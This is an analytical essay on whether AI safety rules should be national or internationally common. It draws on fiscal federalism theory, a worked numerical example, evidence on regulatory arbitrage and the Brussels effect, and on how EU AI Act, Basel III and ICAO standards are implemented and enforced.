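In 1972 the American economist Wallace Oates compared letting each district choose how much of a service to provide with having a central government provide the same amount everywhere. Local choice does better if districts need different amounts and their choices don't affect their neighbours. For example, a seaside town wants more lifeguards than a mountain town, and neither gains from the other's. Central choice does better if every district needs the same amount and the benefits cross boundaries. A town that cleans its sewage pays the whole bill while towns downstream get much of the benefit, so left to itself it will clean too little. If needs differ and effects also spill over, the better system depends on which matters more. Economists call this result the decentralisation theorem.

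By this reasoning, national regulators should decide how accurate hospital software must be, because Norway and Nigeria need different error rates and a mistake in one country harms no patients in the other. The theorem supports a common rule on AI help with biological weapons, because an epidemic would cross borders and all countries need the same protection from it.

The theorem assumes that a central rule has to be the same for everyone. If a central authority knew each country's needs, it could write a different rule for each and account for spillovers, so local choice would have no advantage. The case for national AI rules therefore depends partly on practical limits. A world body wouldn't know what every country needs, and a majority of its members might write rules to suit themselves.

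*Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) found that larger spillovers can favour local over central choice if districts acting alone would spend more than the centre would. They could likewise favour national rules for AI if a treaty ended up weaker than the rules leading countries would have written for themselves.

### The weakest effort, the best effort and the sum

Spillovers also differ in how countries' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished cases in which the result depends on the weakest effort, the best effort or the sum of all efforts. Scott Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) used a similar distinction to explain why countries provide some global public goods but not others. These goods benefit every country, including those that contributed nothing.

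| What decides the result | Example outside AI | A comparable AI task |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest effort | Eradicating polio | Keeping the weights of a dangerous model from being stolen or published |
| The best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Inventing a reliable test for help with biological weapons |
| The sum of efforts | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Collecting incident reports; finding and fixing software flaws |
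| Each country's own effort | Lifeguards on a beach | Setting error rates for hospital software |

When a public good depends on the weakest country's effort, every country has a strong reason to do its part, because its own failure would ruin the result for itself too. That reason weakens when countries differ greatly in wealth or in how much they care about the result. Barrett warns that a treaty may be the wrong instrument for such goods, since every country must join and none can be forced to. Paying for a poorer country's security or training its regulators may do more. For securing model weights, the countries that must take part are currently the few where developers hold dangerous models, plus any where a thief could run a stolen copy.

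One country may supply a best-effort good alone. Anomaly (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's later book of the same name, explains that a country will do this when its own benefit exceeds the whole cost, though each capable country would still rather that another paid. Barrett gives the example of the polio vaccine, whose benefit to the United States alone justified developing it. When no single country gains enough, several have to pool their money, as European governments did for the particle physics laboratory CERN. A good biological-weapons test is probably similar to the polio vaccine, since the American government would gain a lot from having one, but other countries benefit only if it shares the test. Broader safety research may need pooled money, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggested that it could be underfunded for this reason.

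Treaties suit goods that depend on countries' total effort. One missing country does limited damage, so an incident database covering thirty countries would be useful even without the other 160 or so. But each country will tend to contribute too little, because other countries get most of the benefit from its reports.

### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Each country picks a level of strictness, s, and gets a × s − s²/2 from its own rule. Here a is the country's gain from protection per unit of strictness, and s²/2 is the burden of the rule, which grows faster as the rule gets stricter. Each country also gets a spillover of e for every unit of strictness in every other country.

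A country that considers only its own interests will tighten its rule until s = a, because tightening it further would do the country more harm than good. But each unit of tightening also benefits each of the other n − 1 countries by e, so the ideal level is a + (n − 1)e. A country whose rule is above or below that level causes a loss equal to half the square of the gap.

Under separate rules, every country falls short of its ideal by (n − 1)e. Under the best uniform rule, which is the average of the ideals, countries miss their ideals only because a differs between them. A uniform rule is better than separate rules when (n − 1)e exceeds the standard deviation of a, which measures how widely a spreads around its average. This is Oates's trade-off between spillovers and different needs.

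Suppose three countries have a = 2, 4 and 6. The standard deviation is about 1.63, so a uniform rule beats separate ones once e exceeds about 0.82. The table also includes a floor.

| | Strictness in the three countries | Total loss against the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| **e = 0.5** (ideal: 3, 5, 7) | | |
| Separate rules | 2, 4, 6 | 1.5 |
| Uniform rule of 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 4 |
| Floor of 3 | 3, 4, 6 | 1 |
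| **e = 1** (ideal: 4, 6, 8) | | |
| Separate rules | 2, 4, 6 | 6 |
| Uniform rule of 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 4 |
| Floor of 5 | 5, 5, 6 | 3 |

With e = 0.5, the uniform rule moves the first country two units past its ideal. It also lowers the third country from 6 to 5, although the three countries' combined gains would be larger if it rose to 7. The floor avoids both mistakes by raising only the country with the weakest rule. However, the second and third countries still ignore the effects on their neighbours. The floor's advantage also disappears when spillovers are very large. Above an e of about 1.2, the best floor is high enough to bind all three countries, which makes it a uniform rule.

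*Tobin Meets Oates*, a study of public spending, reached a similar result from a different assumption, that people care whether others in the country get enough of a service. It found that, for a relevant range of those preferences, the most efficient system was a central minimum that local governments could add to.

The floor has a political problem because it leaves the first country worse off. With e = 0.5, the first country loses 0.5 and the other two gain 0.5 each. The first country would therefore refuse unless the others compensated it, which they could do out of their gains. With e = 1, it would lose 3.5, and the others would gain 2.5 and 4. Barrett argues that big differences between countries can make a public good easier to supply, because some can compensate others for taking part.

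### What the example omits

The calculation assumes that countries keep their promises. Barrett explains why this gets harder as an agreement grows. Two countries that share a lake can each threaten to start polluting again if the other does, and the threat is credible because neither wants to clean up alone. In a large agreement, members who retaliate against one cheat by abandoning their own efforts hurt themselves and one another, so the cheat may expect them to carry on. Other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, after the United States declined to join. The Montreal Protocol used trade sanctions against countries that stayed out, and Anomaly credits those sanctions with solving the problem. An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI training would resemble the lake agreement, except that each side would find it harder to see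 whether the other was cheating.

The example also assumes that companies spend nothing on adapting to different national rules. Adaptation costs would make a uniform rule look better, but with e = 0.5, they would have to total more than 2.5 before it beat separate rules. A floor wouldn't avoid these costs, since countries could still set different rules above it.

Finally, the example adds up every country's strictness, which is wrong for dangers that depend on the country with the weakest rules. For those dangers, a floor of 5 protects people just as well as a uniform rule of 5 does, and countries that want more protection at home can still have it.

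The spillover e could even be negative. If a strict rule drives a careless developer abroad, the new host and its neighbours may be worse off. Whether this happens is an empirical question.

### Do developers move to countries with weak rules?

People on opposite sides of the argument say that AI developers will move to places with weaker rules. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. The paper criticises the use of this warning to justify weak rules and calls China's supposed AI "wild west" largely a myth. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a United Nations University article, uses the same fear to argue for internationally recognised safety standards, but gives no example of a developer that has moved.

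The best figures on relocation cover young European companies in general. In *New evidence on startup relocation* (2026), a study for the European Commission, Domnick, Compano and colleagues found that between 3.3% and 4.3% of venture-backed start-ups relocate, mostly to the United States, and that about 97% of those keep some operations in their home country. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2025) cites a higher figure, about 10%, for companies already growing fast. It also reports that nearly 30% of European start-ups worth more than $1 billion moved their headquarters between 2008 and 2021. The AI Act can't have caused those moves, because it became law in 2024.

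Founders mention regulation as a reason to relocate, but they also named easier access to venture capital, large unified markets and experienced sales staff in the survey that Portugal Global's *Why innovative startups and scaleups relocate from the EU* summarises. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports another survey, in which 24% of respondents had moved their headquarters because of regulation or were considering it. Because that figure combines the two groups, it gives little indication of how many companies actually move.

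A developer that left the EU would still be subject to the AI Act if it kept selling there. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), some legal scholars see the Act's reach over foreign companies as an attempt to prevent regulatory arbitrage. The paper also cites work arguing that developers can game compute thresholds, for instance by training a model just below the limit. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that some developers may prefer EU countries with more lenient sandboxes, which are schemes where a national authority supervises companies while they try out new systems.

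Arbitrage is most plausible when moving costs little. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) studies sales of crypto tokens after American regulators took a stricter line in July 2017. Sellers could reach buyers worldwide from almost anywhere, so moving a sale to Europe was potentially cheap. A developer can't move the data centre and staff behind a leading model so easily, but someone who has downloaded a model can run it wherever the law is weakest. Arbitrage is therefore a more serious worry for the misuse of published models than for the training of new ones.

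Governments may also weaken rules because they fear that companies will leave or that their economies will fall behind. *The Washington Effect*, from the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis, described European leaders calling for a pause in the AI Act as the United States loosened its own policy. The EU later postponed its high-risk rules. It said the technical standards weren't ready, but fear of competition may also have contributed. So far, that fear has probably influenced AI rules more than developers actually relocating.

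### Do strict rules spread by themselves?

If companies adopt the strictest country's rules everywhere, separate national rules do less harm, because one careful government also protects people in other countries. Scholars call this the Brussels effect. It is "de facto" when companies change what they offer outside the EU, and "de jure" when other governments pass similar laws.

While the AI Act was still a proposal, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted that companies would be most likely to sell EU-compliant products elsewhere if the EU market was too valuable to abandon, its rules were stricter than others, its regulators were capable, customers would tolerate some extra cost, and making two versions was expensive. Two versions cost more if they have to diverge early in development, because the company must then maintain two products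 in parallel, and selling one everywhere may be cheaper. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to sell EU-compliant medical devices and some systems for managing workers elsewhere, but expected this less for credit scoring, which differs from region to region.

The prediction about other governments has been only partly right. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that few had imitated the EU. Peru had passed laws similar to the EU's, and bills in Canada and Brazil were unfinished. South Korea adopted the EU's terms about risk and transparency but not its inspections before launch.

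Governments have copied the topics of the EU's AI rules much more than the obligations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. It compares the provisions in their laws, guidance and strategies on assessing risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous systems or uses, and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the twenty cover at least three of these subjects, but only 22% of the provisions found are in binding law. None of the other nineteen jurisdictions besides the EU legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated.

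The closest copying has happened among American states, where New York and Illinois adopted much of California's law on frontier models. Siegmann and Anderljung had mentioned a possible "California Effect", but they were thinking of California's influence on federal regulation.

Evidence on companies is harder to interpret. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide. Only 13% had a formal AI governance framework, 53% of those referred to the AI Act, and 47% of the companies that referred to it had headquarters outside the EU. That means roughly 100 companies based outside the EU, about 3% of the sample, referred to the Act. Many of them may have had no choice, since the Act binds foreign companies whose systems are used in the EU. Mentioning the Act also doesn't show that a company follows it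 in countries such as Brazil or India.

For advanced AI, the main question is whether companies can comply with EU rules without changing the model. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing arguments. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give only European customers the full documentation, because preparing a second set of documents costs little compared with training a model. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the whole model, and making a different model for each market would be too expensive. Each argument is convincing for some duties. A better safeguard against biological weapons, trained into the model, would probably protect people everywhere, while a summary of training data may not help customers outside the EU. A developer could also put some safeguards in separate filters and switch them off outside the EU, so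 even safety measures won't always spread to other countries.

### What different rules cost companies

Nearly everyone who writes about fragmentation says it is expensive. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) argues that mid-sized firms suffer most because they lack legal departments large enough to follow several sets of rules at once. This is plausible, but the post gives no estimate of the cost.

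The available figures mostly measure the cost of regulation as a whole, not the added cost of differences between national rules. Nearly a quarter of respondents to a founder survey reported by ITPro had spent more than 30% of their budgets on compliance. Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* reported that a third of developers at small European tech companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, while 60% had made no such changes. Even a company selling only in France could have reported these effects. The American trade group CCIA's estimate of $600 billion is more relevant because it concerns replacing different state laws with one, but it measures a gain to the federal budget, not company spending.

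The cost of divergence is the extra amount a company pays because its second and third markets have different rules from its first. For the San Francisco company that reuses one experiment in California, Illinois and the EU, the extra cost is mostly staff time for reports, plus the Illinois audit. That may be small for a company with $20 billion in revenue and prohibitive for one with ten employees, although the heaviest duties in all three American state laws apply only to large developers.

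### Which products Europeans got late or not at all

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, as did 7% in Britain. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then ranked the best model in the world, though developers could build on it immediately.

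GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mainly data protection law and especially its rules on training models with personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. This is weak evidence that the Act caused no delays, because its rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and the AI Office couldn't yet enforce them.

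Britain inherited its data protection law from the EU, so their rules are similar. GovAI attributes the longer European delays to stricter enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Identical laws alone would not have prevented the difference between the two markets. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, quotes John Lidiard, who worked on the study, asking policymakers to take such delays into account when they design AI rules.

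Delays have become rarer. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's video generator Sora was still unavailable in the EU and Britain, and listed earlier delays to products from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that the four companies had delayed in or withheld from either market.

Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, is an important exception among products built on models. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* reports that Apple launched it in September 2026, but not on iPhones, iPads or watches in the EU, and not at all in China. Europeans can use it on Macs. The European dispute is about the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires Apple to open its devices to rival assistants. According to Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, Apple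 says this would endanger users' privacy and that regulators rejected all its proposals. iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá* quotes a reply given to Reuters that withholding the assistant was Apple's decision alone. According to Heute's *Apple-KI*, a Bloomberg journalist said the best case is a European release around the end of March 2027.

These delays are a drawback of strict rules, but they mostly affect people in the EU, whose own institutions made the rules and can change them. In the worked example, they would count as part of s²/2. They aren't a harm that one country does to another, so they give Americans or Brazilians no reason to demand a common rule.

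Foreigners have a stronger complaint about the American directive of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. Europeans lost access because of a decision by a government they can't vote out. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation is.

### Do countries learn from each other's results?

*An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 1999) uses the term "laboratory federalism" for a system in which governments try different policies and copy the ones that work. Defenders of national AI rules rely heavily on this idea.

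Lawmakers have copied one another's AI laws, but mostly before those laws had produced any results. New York and Illinois followed California within months of its law taking effect, too soon for either state to know whether that law made anyone safer. South Korea passed its lighter law in December 2024, only months after the AI Act came into force. These governments learned from one another's texts and from companies' reactions to them, which is useful but much less than the laboratory argument would lead one to expect.

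With its recent changes, the EU comes closer to learning from experience. Markeviciute reports that the European Parliament is considering changes to make data rules more workable for AI development, after years of products arriving late. The lessons come mostly from the EU's own results, though legislators could see that Americans were getting the same products sooner.

In theory, countries may experiment too little with new rules. A country that tries a new rule bears the harm from its mistakes, while every other country can learn from the result without taking that risk, so each has some reason to wait for another to go first. Governments also need to measure the same things to compare their rules. If California and the EU count incidents differently, nobody can tell which law prevents more of them. A common definition of an incident would therefore help people who want different national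 rules as much as those who want a single international set.

### What would settle the question

Researchers will soon be better able to test some of these claims, because the EU's AI Office can now enforce its rules and the New York and Illinois laws are about to take effect. If developers then start training their largest models elsewhere while serving the same customers, the arbitrage argument will be much stronger. If they move only their headquarters, that would add little support. GovAI could extend its count of releases past August 2026 to see whether the AI Act delays them.

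To test the Brussels effect, researchers would have to send the same dangerous requests to the same model from accounts in Paris, Nairobi and São Paulo, and compare the answers. If the safeguards are equally strong, European rules may be protecting people outside Europe too, though the researchers would also need to know whether the developer would have built those safeguards without the rules. Estimating the cost of differing national rules would require companies to disclose what they spent on compliance in their first market and in each one they added.

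The spillover from dangerous capabilities is the hardest to measure, but nobody should wait for a disaster to find out how large it is. Evaluators could run the same biological-weapons safety test on leading models from countries with strict rules, weak rules and no binding rules. If the models from weakly regulated countries were just as safe, a common rule would be less urgent. If one was much less safe and people abroad could use it, they would have good reason to want a common minimum standard, even if no developer had ever moved to escape a law.

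## Whether common standards survive national implementation

A common minimum standard protects people in other countries only if the governments that accept it also carry it out. Supporters of binding international rules doubt that governments will do so unless somebody can compel them. Supporters of the middle position expect shared tests and published evidence to supply much of the pressure needed. Europe's AI Act, bank regulation and civil aviation offer some evidence on who is right.

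A government can fall short of an agreed standard by adopting a weaker rule, or by adopting the standard in full and never enforcing it.

### One European law and 27 groups of enforcers

The AI Act leaves little room for weaker national versions, because an EU regulation is law in all 27 member states without national parliaments having to pass it. Enforcement, however, is divided between the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities, which oversee most of the systems built with them. By 2 August 2025 every state had to name a market surveillance authority, which can take action against AI systems on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify some high-risk systems.

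Most states were late. ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* counted seven that had appointed a regulator shortly after the deadline, with France, Italy and Germany among the missing. By 17 June 2026, nine states had named both kinds of authority, twelve had done part of the work or announced plans, and six had named nobody, according to a table kept by the Future of Life Institute. In November the Russian news site 72news.ru, citing Politico, reported that six states still had no authority and ten had made only provisional decisions. That would leave eleven of the 27 finished, fifteen months after the deadline. (The two lists don't match exactly. Politico's six include Hungary, which appears in the June table as having appointed both authorities by decree.)

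The designs also differ widely. France plans to involve 14 separate bodies, while Poland is building a single new one, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*. Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants and marks women down. Going by the June table, the communications regulator would investigate in Lithuania, the national cybersecurity agency in Italy and a government minister in Hungary, although the Act requires these authorities to be independent and impartial. Officials with different backgrounds could well reach different decisions about the same program. Nobody can check yet, because the rules for hiring systems don't apply until December 2027.

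Missing the deadline has had few consequences for governments so far. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to open formal proceedings against the countries that missed it. The Commission has pressed Estonia to set up its supervision quickly, but the country's justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, said the decisions might come at the start of the next parliament's term. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that she would prefer one central EU authority. Her preference is understandable, because a country of about 1.4 million people would otherwise need its own staff able to judge hiring software, medical devices and border controls.

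### Late standards and different readings of the law

Work at EU level was late too. The AI Act describes in general terms what a high-risk system must achieve and leaves the details to "harmonised standards". A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were meant to finish these standards in 2025 but didn't, according to Diplo's *The gap between AI rules and AI reality*.

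In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the usual final vote on a standard if an earlier consultation had gone well. Comments from that consultation would then be held over until the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first standard, on how a company should manage the quality of its AI systems, appeared in July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, ten weeks after most high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

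The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. It has since published a draft, which says that a program that screens CVs isn't exempt merely because a person makes the final choice. But the Commission still hadn't published the final version on 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Until it does, 27 countries have to use a draft to decide which systems are high-risk.

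National sandboxes for trying out new AI systems could become another source of differing interpretations of the EU AI Act. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, by the law professor Deirdre Ahern, predicts that some states will ask for more than the Act requires and others for less, because they had to design their sandboxes before the Commission had issued detailed rules. A sandbox authority could also give a company guidance that a later harmonised standard contradicts.

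A lenient reading in one country would affect others. A company that follows its sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from fines under the Act and can sell the finished product throughout the EU. However, taking part does not create a presumption that the product complies, so another country's authority could still object to it. Ahern's warning is a forecast based on national plans as of June 2025. The 2026 amendments have since postponed the deadline for opening sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

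### What the EU moved to the centre

The preamble to those amendments, the AI Omnibus (the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), lists delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities among the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The new dates don't depend on the standards being ready, so if the standards were delayed again, companies would have to comply without them unless legislators postponed the rules again.

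The AI Office's new remit covers applications made by the model's own developer or by another company in the same group, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can inspect premises and impose repeated fines until a company complies. The Commission carries out the checks that some systems under the AI Office's supervision need before sale. National authorities can ask the AI Office to act on such a system, and it must tell them within four months whether it will. The AI Office may also open an EU-level regulatory sandbox.

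States keep most of the supervision of organisations that use AI, such as employers, hospitals and banks, where spillovers between countries are usually small.

Centralising enforcement makes it more even, but not necessarily stronger. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the AI Office's powers began in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter, three civil society groups complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

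### How Basel standards become national law

Bank regulators have been turning common standards into national law for much longer. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, founded in 1974, sets minimum standards for banks' capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Its 28 member jurisdictions hold 90% of the world's banking assets, according to the committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments*.

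The Committee's decisions have no legal force, so each member has to write them into its own rules. In the EU, the Parliament and national governments pass a law. In the United States, three federal agencies publish a proposal, take comments and issue a final rule. In Britain, the Bank of England's regulatory arm writes most of the rules itself.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee agreed a stricter set of banking standards, Basel III, and in 2012 it began to grade each member's version. Experts from other jurisdictions compare the domestic rules with the Basel text and estimate how much each difference matters to banks. They award one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. The Committee publishes their reports.

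GlobalCapital's *Regulator Says EU Messed Up Capital Rules* reports that the EU's capital rules were judged "materially non-compliant" with Basel III in 2014. One departure from the standard was a discount on the capital banks needed for loans to small companies. Basel III requires €105,000 of capital for an ordinary €1 million business loan, up from €80,000. The EU multiplied the requirement for small companies by 0.7619, which brought it back to €80,000. European legislators wanted banks to keep lending to small businesses, a typical reason for national adaptation. But the discount meant that two banks with the same published capital ratio, one European and one not, could hold different amounts of capital against the same loans.

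China and India received the top grade for their versions of the same standards, so rich countries with experienced regulators don't always follow standards most faithfully. The EU kept the discount despite the bad grade and later extended it to larger loans.

Most departures from the common standards are smaller. In December 2025 the Basel Committee judged Britain "largely compliant" with its standards on stable funding and on limits to a bank's exposure to any one borrower, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025).

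American banks object to the method. Hugh Carney (2025) argues in *ABA Viewpoint*, an American Bankers Association column, that the assessments should recognise outcomes instead of checking formal compliance. He has a point, because the grades measure how closely a rule matches the agreed text, and a bank can fail under rules that match it well. Switzerland received the top grade for its capital rules in 2013, yet Credit Suisse needed an emergency takeover in March 2023 while still meeting its capital requirements. But judging outcomes would mean waiting for banks to fail, and failures are rare and depend on much besides the rules.

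### The last Basel III package

The Basel Committee agreed the final part of Basel III in December 2017. It dealt with large banks that use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and so how much capital they need. A bank's risk-weighted assets, the total on which regulators base its capital requirement, can't fall below an "output floor" of 72.5% of the figure the standard method gives. If the standard method gives €80 billion and the bank's model gives €40 billion, the bank has to use €58 billion.

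Members of the Basel Committee were supposed to apply its package of bank rules from January 2022, but during the pandemic the Committee gave them another year. The EU applied most of the package from January 2025 but postponed the part on trading risks to 2027. Britain chose January 2027 for most of its version. American regulators proposed their version in 2023 for banks with at least $100 billion in assets, met fierce opposition from the industry and started again. The new proposals, open for comment until 18 June 2026, apply the main revision generally to banks with at least $700 billion in assets or a lot of business abroad, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*.

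One member's delay encouraged others. The EU and Britain both said they were postponing rules partly because they didn't know what the United States would do and didn't want their banks to face stricter trading rules than American competitors. The Basel Committee's *RCAP on timeliness* shows the effect of these delays. The rules on trading risks, where banks compete most directly across borders, are in force in nearly 40% of member jurisdictions, compared with around 80% for the output floor and the new rules on credit risk.

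The package has still survived better than its critics feared. The Basel Committee reports that, with few exceptions, members have announced that banks must apply it by April 2027 or earlier. Checking how members have implemented it will take longer. According to its *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions*, the Committee expects to publish grades for the EU, the United States and China in the second quarter of 2027, more than nine years after the agreement, and these will cover only one part of the package, a limit on total borrowing.

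### Aviation's duty to report differences

In civil aviation, countries may depart from common standards but must disclose the differences. The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states that sets standards for pilots, aircraft, airports and air traffic control. Under Article 38, a country that can't or won't follow a standard must notify ICAO immediately of the difference. When ICAO amends a standard, a country that doesn't change its own rules to match has 60 days to give notice. ICAO then tells all the other members.

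For example, the standard bars pilots aged 65 or over from flying commercial passengers between countries. A country may set a higher limit if it reports the difference, but other countries may then refuse to let those pilots into their airspace. Similarly, Article 33 of the convention requires countries to recognise one another's certificates only if they were issued under rules that meet ICAO's minimum standards.

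Article 38 depends on governments reporting their own shortcomings, and many have filed late or incompletely. A government may also copy a rule perfectly without knowing that its inspectors are failing to apply it. ICAO has therefore audited its members since 1999. Its auditors ask hundreds of questions about a country's laws, staff, licensing, inspections and accident investigations, and check the answers against documents and practice. The country's "effective implementation" score is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers. The world average has been roughly 70% in recent years, so there are large gaps in how countries apply even these old and respected standards.

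When auditors find a failing that puts flights at immediate risk, ICAO publishes a warning. Thailand received one in June 2015, after an audit found that its regulator hadn't properly checked the airlines it had licensed. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in December the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which had a similar effect there. Thailand set up a new regulator, brought in foreign experts and rechecked its international airlines. ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017.

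### The grounding of the 737 MAX

A high audit score doesn't guarantee that a regulator gets every decision right. The United States scored well above the world average, but in March 2017 its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certified the Boeing 737 MAX with a dangerous flaw. A new system could repeatedly push the plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Other regulators accepted the American certificate after limited checks of their own, as their agreements with the FAA encouraged them to do.

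On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond to the fault while Boeing worked on new software. An internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Regulators abroad, who didn't have that analysis, followed the FAA and left the plane in service.

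| Date in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 March | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, killing all 157 people on board |
| 11 March | China and Indonesia ground the aircraft; the FAA tells other regulators that it considers the plane airworthy |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain, the EU and others suspend flights; the FAA says its review gives "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" |
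| 13 March | Canada bans the plane, citing satellite data that suggested a similarity between the crashes; the United States grounds it hours later |

The regulators that moved first had no better explanation of the crashes than the FAA did. China grounded the aircraft because two new planes of the same type had crashed soon after take-off, while the FAA wanted data linking the two accidents. China's decision protected its passengers from a third crash two days before passengers in the United States were protected. No third crash happened in those two days, so nobody can say that the early groundings saved lives, but the danger was real, and the regulators that judged independently removed it sooner.

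The four months after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash are a stronger argument against deference. Dozens of regulators could have grounded the plane then, but all of them relied on the FAA, which had certified it and underestimated the problem. In October 2019, a review by experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA found that the FAA hadn't fully understood the plane's new flight control system, partly because Boeing hadn't described it as a whole in the certification documents.

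After that, other regulators relied less on the FAA. The FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020. The EU followed in January 2021, after its own review and test flights, and imposed extra conditions. China waited until December 2021. These decisions cost airlines money, but mutual recognition survived. Regulators still accept one another's certificates for most aircraft, while keeping the right to review them.

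The early groundings also show that suspending a product takes much less expertise than certifying it. Singapore doesn't build large airliners, but it acted before the EU and the United States, which do. A country with few AI evaluators could likewise accept foreign test results and still reserve the power to suspend a model after a serious incident. This would work for a model that a company runs in its own data centres, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

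### Why some standards held better than others

| | EU AI Act | Basel standards | Aviation standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks governments | The European Commission | Experts from other members | ICAO auditors |
| What the public sees | Which authorities each state has named | A grade and a detailed report | Scores and urgent warnings |
| What a failing government risks | A court case and possible fines | Criticism | Restrictions on its airlines |
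| Help for weak regulators | Guidance and meetings with other states | Training | Training and visiting experts |

Publishing a poor assessment doesn't reliably make governments comply. The EU kept its discount for small-company loans after the Basel Committee publicly gave it a bad grade, while Thailand reformed its aviation regulator once foreign governments restricted its airlines. Formal enforcement powers don't guarantee compliance either. The European Commission, unlike the Basel Committee, can take a member state to court, but most states still missed the AI Act's first deadline. Governments evidently worry less about a slow and uncertain fine than about a quick loss of business.

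Market penalties work best on countries that depend more on foreign markets than other countries depend on theirs. Thailand, for example, depends on tourists who arrive by air. But few governments would shut out American or European banks because of a bad Basel grade. The plan to certify countries for AI has the same weakness.

Penalties alone can't make a country apply a standard if it lacks the skills to do so. Thailand needed outside experts as well as pressure, and fining Estonia wouldn't give it people who can examine medical AI. The Basel Committee has needed to offer less help because most of its members already had experienced bank supervisors. Its main problem has been large members that could carry out the standard but preferred not to.

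Timing may also explain some of the pattern. Governments wrote the first Basel III rules soon after a crisis, when voters were angry with banks. They reached the last package years later, when bankers' complaints about its cost carried more weight. Support for an AI standard agreed soon after a serious incident could fade in the same way, so governments would do well to set up the audits before public attention moves on.

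### How AI differs from banking and aviation

Banks can still use a capital standard ten years after regulators agree on it, but AI changes much faster, and a test of whether a model helps novices build a weapon may be out of date within months. It would therefore be better for national laws to refer to the current version of a test than to reproduce its text. Auditors could still review the regulators themselves every few years, because the questions about staff, powers and independence change slowly.

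The most advanced AI also comes from only a few developers. This makes it practical to supervise them centrally, as the EU has chosen to do, and it reduces the harm when countries that host no developer are late in setting up their authorities. But it puts most of the responsibility on one or two home regulators, as with Boeing and the FAA, which let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. If California or the US government misjudged a model, other governments would need their own evidence to notice.

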